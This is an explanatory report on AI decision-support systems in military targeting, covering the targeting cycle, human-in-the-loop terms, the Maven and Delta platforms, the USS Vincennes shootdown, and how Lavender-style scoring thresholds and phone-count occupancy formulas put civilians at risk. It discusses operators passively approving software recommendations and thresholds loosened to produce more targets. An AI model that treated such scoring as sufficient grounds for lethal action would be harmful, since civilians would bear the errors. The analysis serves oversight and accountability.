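# Human judgement and algorithmic recommendations in weapon and situational-awareness systems

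## Decision support, autonomous weapons and the steps of a targeting decision

For decades, armed forces have used computers to help plan attacks. Newer software does more of the planning. It combines satellite images, drone footage and intercepted communications, estimates what an enemy will do next, suggests people or buildings to attack, and proposes which weapons to use. With most of these systems, a person must still approve the strike, but militaries, lawyers and researchers disagree about how much that person really decides.

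According to a defence official cited in Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), the US military might use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, to rank lists of targets and recommend which to strike first, with people vetting the advice. An officer who receives such a ranking would formally still control the whole decision, and could reorder the list, remove a target or send the whole list back. But other people chose what went on the list, and the software set the order. To redo the ranking, the officer would need time and the underlying intelligence. An officer with only the ranking and a minute to review it can either agree or hold up the operation without being able to say why.

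### Two kinds of system

The software in this example is a decision support system, which gives a person analyses, predictions or recommendations but does not carry out the decision itself. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) compared the two in SIPRI's June 2025 paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*.

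According to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), decision support systems do up to three things. They describe, for instance by filtering reports and flagging the relevant ones; they predict, for instance by forecasting enemy troop movements; and they recommend, by nominating targets or presenting a course of action (a plan for which forces do what, when and with which weapons). None of this requires AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed with a fixed formula. Autonomous weapons do not require AI either; some classifications include landmines among them.

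An autonomous weapon carries out a targeting decision that people made beforehand in general terms, such as "attack radars of this type in this area". A decision support system informs a decision about a particular target, and a person then acts on that decision. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same error in a decision support system harms nobody until a person accepts the output and acts.

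Autonomous weapons and decision support systems also require human judgement at different times. The person who activates an autonomous weapon has to predict how it will behave, and that prediction becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the more its surroundings change. The user of a decision support system can in principle judge each case as it arises, but has to decide how far to trust the system's output.

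In practice, a single setting can separate a decision-support system from an autonomous weapon. SIPRI gives the example of the US Patriot air defence missile system. In manual mode, the Patriot detects and selects a target, and an operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, it engages the target without the operator, using the same missile and radar.

Blanchard and Bruun argue that a decision support system becomes a de facto autonomous weapon when operators passively approve whatever the software recommends. This can happen without any change to the system's settings, because operators still give their approval but no longer use their judgement to reject recommendations.

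Weapons can also blur the line between decision support and autonomy. The US Defense Department calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical in which a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. A person approved the formation as a target, but it no longer exists in that form. The department's definition does not settle how tightly a target group must be bounded, so it is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If the definition is read loosely enough, an operator could select targets by doing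 little more than choosing a category.

### The targeting cycle

An attack results from a long administrative process that militaries call the targeting cycle, and a person can keep or lose influence at any point in it. Blanchard and Bruun condense several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, developing targets, executing the mission and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons are used only during execution, but decision support can be used in almost any phase. Its use in setting goals is still mostly an aspiration.

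The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes the six phases of the US version in detail. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which draws on documents that Bloomberg had seen. The 2018 text is still a good guide to the human tasks that software might now assist with or take over.

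In the first phase, the joint force commander states the purpose of the operation. The commander also sets priorities among targets, sets criteria for identifying them, and decides who else may validate targets or approve the final list. Planners and analysts agree on measures for judging whether an attack worked.

The second phase turns an enemy force into a list. Analysts break a system such as air defence into components (radar sites, airfields, missile batteries) and judge how much each one matters and how vulnerable it is. When somebody nominates an entity as a possible target, staff open an electronic folder on it and fill in the intelligence, planning and legal details. Two checks follow, and they differ in force:

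- Vetting asks intelligence agencies whether the entity really is what the folder describes. It is optional, and the doctrine reserves it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or with a possible civilian use as well as a military one. A doubtful answer does not bind the commander.
- Validation asks whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when troops may use force. A board or similar body does this before the target goes on the joint target list or, if limits apply to how forces may attack it, on a restricted list.

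Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and religious sites. Military units then nominate targets from the validated lists for a given period, and staff merge the nominations into one draft list, ranked by priority. The draft may hold more targets than the force can attack, so planners draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out. A ranking error can change which targets forces attack first and which they leave alone.

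In the third phase, specialists called weaponeers work out which weapon, and how many, would produce the desired damage. Trained and certified staff estimate the harm to civilians and civilian property. The Joint Chiefs say that nobody may decide whether to authorise such a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds a set level, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

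In phase four the commander formally approves the draft list, rejects it, or approves it with changes. Planners then assign forces and issue orders. In phase five the attacking units plan the attack in detail and check that the target is at the location given in its folder, that attacking it still serves the objective, and that it has been correctly identified. In the last phase analysts assess the damage and recommend whether to attack again.

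By the time the list reaches the commander, many people have made smaller judgements that the commander will not repeat. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. This is a good reason to look beyond the final approval. Software that fills in the folders, or decides which ones people open, can shape an attack even if it plays no part in that approval.

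### Targets prepared in advance and targets found on the day

The cycle just described can take as long as necessary, and the Joint Chiefs call it deliberate targeting. It produces planned targets, some with a fixed time of attack and others "on call", meaning that forces have a plan and are waiting for the chance to use it.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets that emerge during operations, usually within the current 24 hours. Some are already on a list but were not selected for the period. Others are unexpected, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel. Staff go through a compressed sequence of six steps. They find a possible target, fix its location and identity, track it, choose a weapon and check the restrictions (the doctrine calls this step "target"), engage it, and assess the result. Finding, fixing and tracking depend mostly on sensors and intelligence. The decisions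 are concentrated in the "target" and "engage" steps, where someone weighs the risks, makes sure friendly forces are clear and gives the order.

The same general standards of diligence apply to both kinds of targeting, but the doctrine accepts that staff may know a dynamic target in less detail before they attack it. They need only enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements. The Joint Chiefs also note that when the system that detects and identifies a target can also attack it, the first two steps can happen almost at once. So people have the least time for the targets they know least about, and fast recommendations are most useful and hardest to check for these targets.

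### In, on and out of the loop

The human role is usually described as in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts after activation without anyone approving or supervising the individual attack.

Just Security roughly matches having an operator in the loop to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, and having one on the loop to its "operator-supervised" weapons. The same article gives an example of a drone that can fit either category. Anduril, a US arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can run a whole mission by itself. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator must make the final call to engage or abort,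 which puts the operator in the loop. The company and its customers chose this requirement and could change it without changing what the drone is able to do.

Official policy may be moving along the same scale. The April 2026 doctrine, as quoted in Wondrasek's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (2026), includes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and treats them as an evolution from today's human-in-the-loop systems. This sounds like a human on the loop, though much depends on which actions the AI initiates, since tasking a drone to take another photograph is much less consequential than firing a missile.

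Terms such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's position in a decision process, but not what that person knows or has time to do. Nadibaidze and colleagues stress that research on autonomy in weapons has found that having a human in or on the loop does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement. There is also more than one loop. If software builds a target list with no one approving each entry, and an officer approves every strike from the list, the officer is in the loop for the strikes but not for the selection of targets.

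### Four functions

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), a paper from engineering psychology, divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

The model has ten levels for the choosing function. At the lowest level, the person gets no help. Around the middle, the computer suggests a single option. One level up, it carries out that option if the person approves, and at the next level it goes ahead unless the person vetoes the option within a limited time. At the highest level, the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. A human in the loop, who must approve the action, and a human on the loop, who can veto it, are therefore only one level apart.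 If the person does nothing, the computer acts only in the second case.

Separating the four functions makes the earlier examples easier to compare. The officer with the ranked list receives heavily automated analysis and a recommended choice, but the action stays manual. The Patriot's two modes are almost identical in the first three functions and differ in the last. The Maven Smart System, which the US military uses in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), is a digital map that merges sensor feeds. Such a map automates much of the information gathering and may leave the choice to the user. A person can therefore have full control over whether a weapon fires and still depend on a machine for all the information relevant to that decision.

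Parasuraman and colleagues write that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". An analyst who used to search images for vehicles now checks vehicles that software has marked. Skill at the old task does not ensure skill at the new one. The analyst also has less reason to look at the unmarked parts of the image.

### What supporters and critics expect

Supporters point out that modern sensors produce more data than analysts can read, so staff will miss things, including signs of civilians. SIPRI describes the intended benefit as better, faster and more consistent decisions, with the time saved going to harder questions. Some commentators also expect better estimates of civilian harm, for instance from software that maps the infrastructure around a target. According to Anna Rosalie Greipl's *Deciding with AI Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025), others in industry and AI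 research go further and argue that algorithms can overcome human bias and error. These benefits do not require taking the decision away from people. Nadibaidze's *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* quotes Frank Whitworth, then head of the US agency that ran Maven, calling it a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker".

Critics expect the human role in targeting to become a formality. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, they warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Nadibaidze cites the political scientist Charli Carpenter, who fears less that machines will replace human decision-makers than that they will make human decisions "too robotic". People may also rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy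 warrants, which researchers call automation bias. The term "decision support" also assumes that these systems improve decisions, which ought to be demonstrated.

The critics have the stronger argument on bias. Greipl points out that developers build their own assumptions into a system, including what a threat looks like. Software that flags suspicious movement may flag a civilian whose disability affects how they walk, because the training data contained few such people. If the operator shares the assumption, nobody catches the mistake. A machine can therefore be biased even though it may well be free of fatigue and anger. Greipl still thinks such systems could help people make better decisions, especially well away from the front line, and does not conclude that armies should do without them.

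The effect of speed is harder to judge, because both sides may be right about the same software. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues that human judgement remained central to targeting in the US campaign against Iran, but that AI changed how it works. If software does an analyst's hour of work in a minute, a commander can use the time saved to check the result or to attack more targets. An army under fire has strong reasons to attack more targets.

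## How sensor data become a picture of the battlefield

A commander who has time to check a target also needs information to check it against. At a command post, a target usually appears as a symbol on a digital map. Several programs have already processed the radar returns, video frames or intercepted calls behind that symbol, each passing on a summary and discarding the rest.

The map should give the commander situational awareness. In the usual account, which the American engineer Mica Endsley set out in 1995, situational awareness has three levels. At the first, a person perceives the relevant things in an area, such as six vehicles on a road. At the second, the person understands what they mean, perhaps that a missile battery is moving into position. At the third, the person projects what is likely to happen next, for example that the battery could fire within the hour. An officer who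 misses the vehicles will get the other two levels wrong as well. Because the levels describe what a person knows, an officer can have little situational awareness even when the screen displays material for all three.

For a long time software mostly served the first level, by finding and marking objects, but it now supplies some of the other two. Large language models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns across time and help analysts interpret an enemy's intent, according to a former Maven technology chief cited in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. *Raven Sentry*, an article from the US Army War College, describes an example of projection from Afghanistan, where US intelligence staff used a program to predict which areas insurgents might attack. The program drew on environmental factors, open-source imagery,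 news reports and social media posts, and analysts then concentrated on the areas it identified.

### Detection and classification

OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), which reproduces the start of a Bloomberg report, describes an exercise at a US Army base in 2020. A program scanned satellite images and flagged one object, a decommissioned tank, for soldiers to confirm. Such a program has to separate a patch of the image from its background (detection) and assign the patch to a category (classification). Developers train it on images that people have labelled. Maven's training set held at least 4 million images of military objects, according to the online encyclopedia article *Project Maven*.

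The model draws a box around each object it detects and gives the object a label and a confidence score. The score is a reliable estimate of the probability that the label is right only if developers have compared past scores with the true answers, and only while new images resemble the old ones. A model trained on desert scenes can give a high score to a wrong label in a snowy forest.

People set a threshold, and the system hides every box that scores below it. If the threshold is 0.5, an object with a score of 0.49 looks the same on the screen as bare ground. The system usually hides the rejected labels too, so a viewer who sees "tank" cannot tell whether "armoured ambulance" scored almost as high.

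A lower threshold catches more real tanks and produces more false alarms. Because tanks are rare, the false alarms can easily outnumber them. Suppose an image covers 10,000 squares of ground and 100 of them contain a tank. A model flags 90 of those 100 squares and 2 per cent of the 9,900 empty ones, which makes 198 false alarms. The supplier could truthfully advertise that the model classifies almost 98 per cent of the squares correctly, but its precision, the share of flagged squares that really contain a tank, is only 31 per cent.

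### Linking detections into tracks

A detection is valid only for the moment it is made. To follow a moving object, software links successive detections into a track, a numbered record of the object's position, speed and direction. At each update, the software calculates where the object should be, searches for a new detection near that point, adds the best match to the track and corrects the estimate. If it finds no match, perhaps because a truck has driven under trees, it can keep moving the object's symbol on the display along the last estimated course for a while.

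Tracking mistakes are most likely when objects come close together. When two vehicles meet at a crossroads, for example, the software may attach the first vehicle's number to the second. The label moves with the number, so "rocket launcher", which an analyst correctly assigned an hour ago, can end up on a grocery van without any change on the screen. The viewer sees an unbroken line and cannot tell which parts come from detections and which parts the software calculated.

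### Fusing the sources

Data fusion combines reports from different sensors into one estimate. The software converts the reports to a common clock and map coordinates, works out which reports concern the same object, and merges those.

A standard method for combining position reports weights each sensor by the inverse square of its typical error. Suppose a radar with a typical error of 100 metres and a drone camera with a typical error of 50 metres report a truck at points 200 metres apart. The camera's report counts four times as much, so the truck's symbol appears on the map 40 metres from the camera's point. If the sensors had detected two different trucks, the map would show a single truck where neither one is.

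Agreement between sources should raise confidence in an identification, but only if the sources are independent. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a truck carries rockets, and each of two independent sensors would by itself raise that to 80 per cent, or odds of 4 to 1. Together they give odds of 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. If the second report only repeats the first, because somebody wrote it after watching the same drone video, the probability is still 80 per cent. An officer who sees two sources listed beside a symbol cannot tell these cases apart unless the system has recorded where each report came from.

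### Drawing the map

The finished symbol has sharp edges and marks a single point, even if the actual position is uncertain by hundreds of metres. Symbols also come in only a few colours and shapes. The *Project Maven* article says that yellow boxes on Maven's display outline potential targets, while blue boxes outline either friendly forces or no-strike zones.

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that Maven restricts data and adapts the interface to a user's role and security clearance, so two people may not be looking at the same map. This lets American staff share a picture with allies without revealing every secret, but a user may be unable to judge what is missing.

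A viewer who can open the original image behind a symbol can recover some of the information that earlier steps dropped. Objects that fell below the threshold are still missing from the picture, and checking the image behind each symbol takes time.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon began Project Maven in April 2017 because American drones were filming more video than people could watch. In one case, five people watched drone video all day and still missed a lot, the journalist Katrina Manson says in the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). By 2019, the drones had collected more than 4 million hours of footage in the Middle East, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues.

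*How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Project Maven, describes how the project started. A colleague of Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who would run Maven, paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. In the demonstration, a white dot appeared on the screen whenever a specific object did. The demonstration persuaded the deputy secretary of defense, and by the end of the year the team had software in use in Somalia.

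Cukor also wanted a map on which a user could click on such a dot to get its coordinates. Google, an early partner, did not renew its contract after employees protested in 2018. Palantir, an American data-integration company, built the prototype that became the Maven Smart System. CSIS explains that "Maven" can refer either to a programme that includes image-recognition models or to the Palantir platform that displays their output together with much other data. The models' accuracy in recognising tanks therefore does not measure the reliability of the whole map.

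In 2024 the platform drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, and CSIS's industry contacts say the number has since grown significantly. Such a platform can combine sources including drone video, several kinds of radar, intercepted signals and written documents. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026) also lists weather and troop locations. Cukor told an interviewer that before such systems existed, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing them.

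Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer says a single display now does the work of eight or nine systems. This is an improvement, because staff used to carry some information around as printouts, and copying by hand is slow and causes errors. But someone copying a location from one terminal to another could notice that the two disagreed, while a fused display may never show that disagreement to anyone.

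All the US armed services and the Coast Guard use the platform, which had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims that the number doubles every six months, from which CSIS infers roughly 80,000 users by May 2026. In March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make the platform a formally budgeted programme, and the US Army is adding it to its training.

NATO bought its own version in the spring of 2025. By July 2026 the alliance was using it to track Russian troops, analyse intelligence and plan operations, according to Channel 24's *НАТО розгорнуло систему штучного інтелекту Palantir для відстеження військ Росії* (2026), a Ukrainian report citing The Times. Poland signed its own contract in November 2026 (Adamowski, *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, 2026). The deal is worth $300 million and covers every branch of the Polish forces (Udinmwen, *Poland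 is bringing Palantir into every military branch*, 2026).

### Ukraine's Delta

Ukraine's equivalent, Delta, began on the front line. Aerorozvidka, a group of volunteer drone and software specialists, developed it with the armed forces, and the government formally approved its use in February 2023. Soldiers can open it in a browser on a laptop, tablet or phone. It puts drone video, satellite images, sensor data and reports from people on one map. Ukraine's defence ministry has also added software that recognises vehicles in video, so Delta differs from Maven mainly in emphasis.

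Many markers on Delta come from people who entered what they saw. Two soldiers can report the same tank twice, and a frightened observer can report the wrong location. Such mistakes tend to be scattered, whereas a flaw in a recognition model recurs in every image of the same kind. A soldier a few kilometres away may also know that a marker is wrong and correct it, which an analyst on another continent can rarely do. Wide access also creates a security risk. In December 2022 Ukraine's cyber-response team warned of phishing messages aimed at Delta's users, and a stolen login could let an enemy read the map or perhaps add false markers.

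### How often the recognition is right

There are few published figures on Maven's accuracy, and they do not all measure the same thing. A week after its first combat trials began in late 2017, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy, according to a Defense One report cited in Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Manson's reporting on the same early period, as Kraus describes it, is much less favourable. Special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, and even after it had begun to help them, more than half of its detections were wrong. Both figures could be correct, because a model can classify most things correctly while most of its alerts are false, as in the example of the 10,000 squares.

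The most often quoted figures come from Manson's Bloomberg report of February 2024, whose opening OODA Loop reproduces. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, the army formation that developed the system for targeting. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions. The comparison between people and software is useful, but it covers one formation and an old generation of models, and a single percentage does not show how many false alarms there were.

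The drop in performance under bad conditions fits what happened in Ukraine in early 2022, when, Bateman and Manson recount, the models were not adapted to snow, tanks or Ukraine. Staff gathered more satellite images, had the companies retrain the models overnight, and used the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv as training material. In the 18th Airborne's own exercises, soldiers noticed that recognition worsened as the weather changed, and developers improved it, according to Probasco. The soldiers could notice this only because they knew what the models should have recognised in the images.

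Newer public measurements of the same kind are hard to find. Frank Whitworth of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) claimed by 2024 that its models matched or exceeded people at detecting, classifying and tracking objects. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the agency has since created evaluation criteria and a "model card", a standard document describing each model, and has accredited two models. This is progress, but outsiders can learn little from accreditation without the error rates. The agency did give a figure for speed. The delay in processing images through its models improved by 80 per cent in a year, according to The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*.

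Computer vision has improved a great deal since 2024, so 60 per cent probably understates the accuracy of today's models in familiar conditions. How much accuracy they still lose in unfamiliar conditions matters more, because wars often begin in places that the training images do not cover. People are not a perfect standard either. The analysts in the 2024 comparison got about one object in six wrong, and during one early American raid an algorithm spotted someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

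### The USS Vincennes

Accurate data do not guarantee an accurate understanding. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with about 290 people on board, over the Persian Gulf. The ship carried Aegis, then the most advanced system for tracking aircraft and directing missiles at them, but the crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

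The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's recollections with the Aegis system's data tapes. Aegis detected the aircraft at 900 feet, 47 nautical miles away. The tapes show that it climbed continuously, stayed within its civilian air corridor and transmitted a civilian identification code. About seven minutes after the first detection, the captain turned the firing key, and the missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that Aegis had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate.

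The display's design made altitude hard to see. Its four large screens could show each track's position, course, speed and identity, but not its altitude in real time, so the crew had to read altitude from individual consoles. An early press account, the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*, said the screens could not show speed in real time either, but the official description says they could display speed.

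The label "F-14" came from an operator who had picked up a brief military identification signal. The signal may have come from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters and airliners shared. The operator's equipment did not automatically follow the aircraft he had selected, so he had to adjust its range by hand. He announced an F-14, and the identification went into the system. From then on, an accurate radar track carried a wrong label, which looked the same on a screen as a label from a sensor.

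As the airliner approached, another crew member repeatedly reported that it was losing altitude, although his own read-out would have shown it climbing. The officer advising the captain on air threats did not check the read-out directly in front of him. The captain was fighting a gun battle with small Iranian boats and relied on what he heard. One of the officers testified, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people." The regional commander, General George Crist, thought the most likely explanation was stress combined with "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening misperceive evidence that does not fit.

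The senior officers disagreed about how much the last report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was closing fast from a military airfield and had not answered repeated warnings.

A later Navy account, *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), gives a different reason for the false descent. According to Cox, the captain asked about the aircraft by its old track number, 4474. By then the system had matched the airliner to another ship's track, number 4131, and had reassigned 4474 to a distant US Navy jet that was descending. If Cox is right, the captain received correct information about the wrong aircraft, and the system's reuse of track numbers was partly to blame. Crist attributes the error to perception and unchecked reports. In both accounts, the ship's own radar showed the airliner climbing.

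Cox also describes the USS Sides, a nearby frigate with less sophisticated equipment. Its captain saw that the aircraft was climbing steadily and that there were no fighter radar signals, and judged it to be civilian. He assumed the Vincennes had a better picture than he did, so he did not pass on his assessment.

The wrong picture then reached Washington. Crowe first told the public that the plane had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and was outside its normal corridor. The investigation contradicted these statements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crowe later recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens.

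### Old records on a fresh map

A crew can also read the display correctly and still be wrong, because parts of the map may be years older than the rest. The vehicle tracks may be seconds old and the satellite image may date from this morning, while the label on a building comes from a database entry that an analyst wrote ten years ago. New sensor data refresh the tracks and the image but not the label, so a barracks that has become a clinic stays labelled a barracks until somebody changes the entry. Because the software shows all three on the same map, the old label looks as current as the rest.

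This appears to have happened with the school in Minab, Iran, that a US missile hit in February 2026. The building once lay inside a military compound, and a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). American intelligence maps did not record the change. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) points out that a reviewer who looked only at a current image would have had little reason to doubt the old label. The new walls and separate entrance stood out only when compared with older photographs.

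Software can make that comparison, but in the practice Albergotti describes, human reviewers request it after they notice something odd, so a site that looks normal may never be checked this way. Armed forces could run the comparison on every fixed site before an attack and display beside each label the date a person last confirmed it.

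## How software nominates targets and proposes plans

Even with a perfectly accurate map, staff must still decide which of its thousands of symbols to attack, in what order and with which weapons. Software can now do much of this work too. It scores people and places, discards those below a threshold, ranks the rest, matches them with weapons, estimates the harm to civilians and drafts a plan. Each calculation depends on numbers and definitions that people supply, and those choices can affect who gets attacked as much as the quality of the software does.

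### Scoring by resemblance

Image-recognition software can find tanks because tanks look alike. Members of an armed group who live among civilians have no common appearance, so software that searches for them compares people's records instead.

Human Rights Watch (2024) gives a probable explanation of how Lavender, an Israeli program, scores residents of Gaza. The explanation draws on a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, about a tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology.

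Specialists call the method positive-unlabelled learning. Developers take the records of people whom intelligence officers already suspect of belonging to an armed group, label them as positive examples, and leave everyone else's unlabelled. The algorithm looks for characteristics more common among the positive examples than in the rest of the population, then scores each unlabelled person by how closely their record matches. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, suggests that these characteristics may include sharing a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses.

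The unlabelled group contains undiscovered militants as well as civilians, so developers cannot measure the error rate just by counting how many unlabelled people the program flags. Somebody has to investigate the people it flags. The positive examples are also a biased sample, because they include only the people intelligence officers managed to find. If those people were unusually careless with their phones, the program will be best at finding other careless people.

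A characteristic can also change meaning after training. In peacetime, a person who keeps changing phones and addresses may be hiding from surveillance. During a bombing campaign, hundreds of thousands of civilians leave home and borrow or lose phones, so their records start to look more like those of people evading surveillance.

Training labels depend on how membership is defined. *Lavender* (Abraham 2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, cites a source who worked with the team that trained the program. According to the source, the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run internal security ministry in the training data. A program trained this way will give high scores to people who communicate like rescue workers. Better software would not remove this error, because the program has learned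 correctly from its examples.

Similar methods can score places. Israeli developers trained an image-recognition program to search thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas fighters used to conceal digging for buried rockets. In the Washington Post investigation *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a former officer said that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. This is a much better use of resemblance than scoring people by their chat groups, because fabric over a hole is physical evidence about that particular place, and an analyst can look at the photograph and disagree.

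### Where to set the threshold

A score can lead to harm only after someone decides how high it must be for a person to become a candidate for attack. An invented example shows how much depends on this threshold.

Suppose a million people live in an area and 20,000 of them are combatants. A program correctly flags 90 per cent of the combatants, or 18,000 people, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 980,000, or 9,800 people. Its list contains 27,800 names. The precision is 18,000 divided by 27,800, or about 65 per cent, so roughly one person in three on the list is a civilian. Overall accuracy looks far better, at 98.8 per cent, as it did with the rare tanks in the satellite image.

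Now suppose an officer wants more targets and loosens the threshold, so that the program identifies 95 per cent of combatants and wrongly flags 3 per cent of civilians.

| | Stricter threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Combatants flagged | 18,000 | 19,000 |
| Civilians flagged | 9,800 | 29,400 |
| Combatants missed | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Precision | about 65% | about 39% |
| Overall accuracy | 98.8% | about 97% |

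Overall accuracy hardly changes, but most of the people on the list are now civilians. The change adds 1,000 combatants and 19,600 civilians, so about 95 per cent of the additions are civilians. An officer who looks only at the list's average quality will not see how bad the additions are.

Precision can also fall when the threshold stays the same. If only 5,000 combatants remain among the million people, because the rest have died, fled or stopped fighting, the program with the stricter threshold flags 4,500 combatants and 9,950 civilians, a precision of about 31 per cent. A program that performed well in the first month of a war can do much worse in the sixth, even if it catches the same share of combatants and wrongly flags the same share of civilians.

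A data scientist can calculate these figures for any threshold, but not which threshold is right. A stricter threshold puts fewer civilians on the list of people to attack, but leaves more combatants free to kill soldiers and civilians on the other side. The officer who chooses the threshold is therefore judging whom to endanger, and does so for everybody in the area before anyone has looked at any individual case. Sylvia (2025) argues that a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

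In Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly set Lavender's threshold. One of them, whom Abraham calls B., said that superiors constantly pressed his unit for more targets, and that on days with too few, the unit attacked people with lower scores. If that is accurate, the demand for targets determined how much evidence was enough. A commander could prevent this by fixing the threshold in writing and requiring a senior officer's signature to lower it.

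### Ranking, weapons and expected civilian harm

Klare reports that US commanders can use the Maven Smart System to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. The ranking depends on what counts as important, which the commander's objectives should determine.

A program that ranks people by multiplying their importance by the probability that the identification is right can put someone it has probably misidentified at the top of the list. Suppose planners value a battalion commander at 10 points and a foot soldier at 1. A man with a 30 per cent chance of being the commander gets 3 points and ranks above a man who is 90 per cent likely to be a foot soldier, who gets 0.9. Staff can avoid this by applying a minimum probability before they rank anyone.

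Matching weapons to targets also depends on a human choice about what the attack should achieve. Making a building unusable for a day may take a different weapon from destroying its contents. In *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) doubt that AI can reliably match weapons to targets for air attacks. They would have software gather the information on available weapons, aircraft, crews and fuel, and have experienced people choose the weapon and tactics.

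Estimates of civilian harm depend on how many people are in a building, which is even more uncertain. A soldier told The Washington Post how his unit estimated this for a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Software counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower to estimate how many people were in the district, then divided the result by the number who normally lived there. If this occupancy rate was 25 per cent or less, the display showed a green light, and the unit could pass the building to a commander, who would decide whether to bomb it.

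The formula produces a definite answer from poor data. Suppose 10,000 people normally live in a district and the phone count suggests that 2,000 remain. The formula puts occupancy at 20 per cent, and the light is green. If half the people still there have phones without power, the true figure is 40 per cent. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel had cut Gaza's electricity supply and that attacks had heavily damaged the telephone network. Many children have no phone. A district average also cannot show that fifty displaced people are sheltering in one building while the buildings around it are empty.

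A building can still have people in it even when its green light is correct. In a block where 80 people used to live, 25 per cent occupancy is 20 people. The soldier thought calling residents to ask whether they were home would have been more accurate, though far slower.

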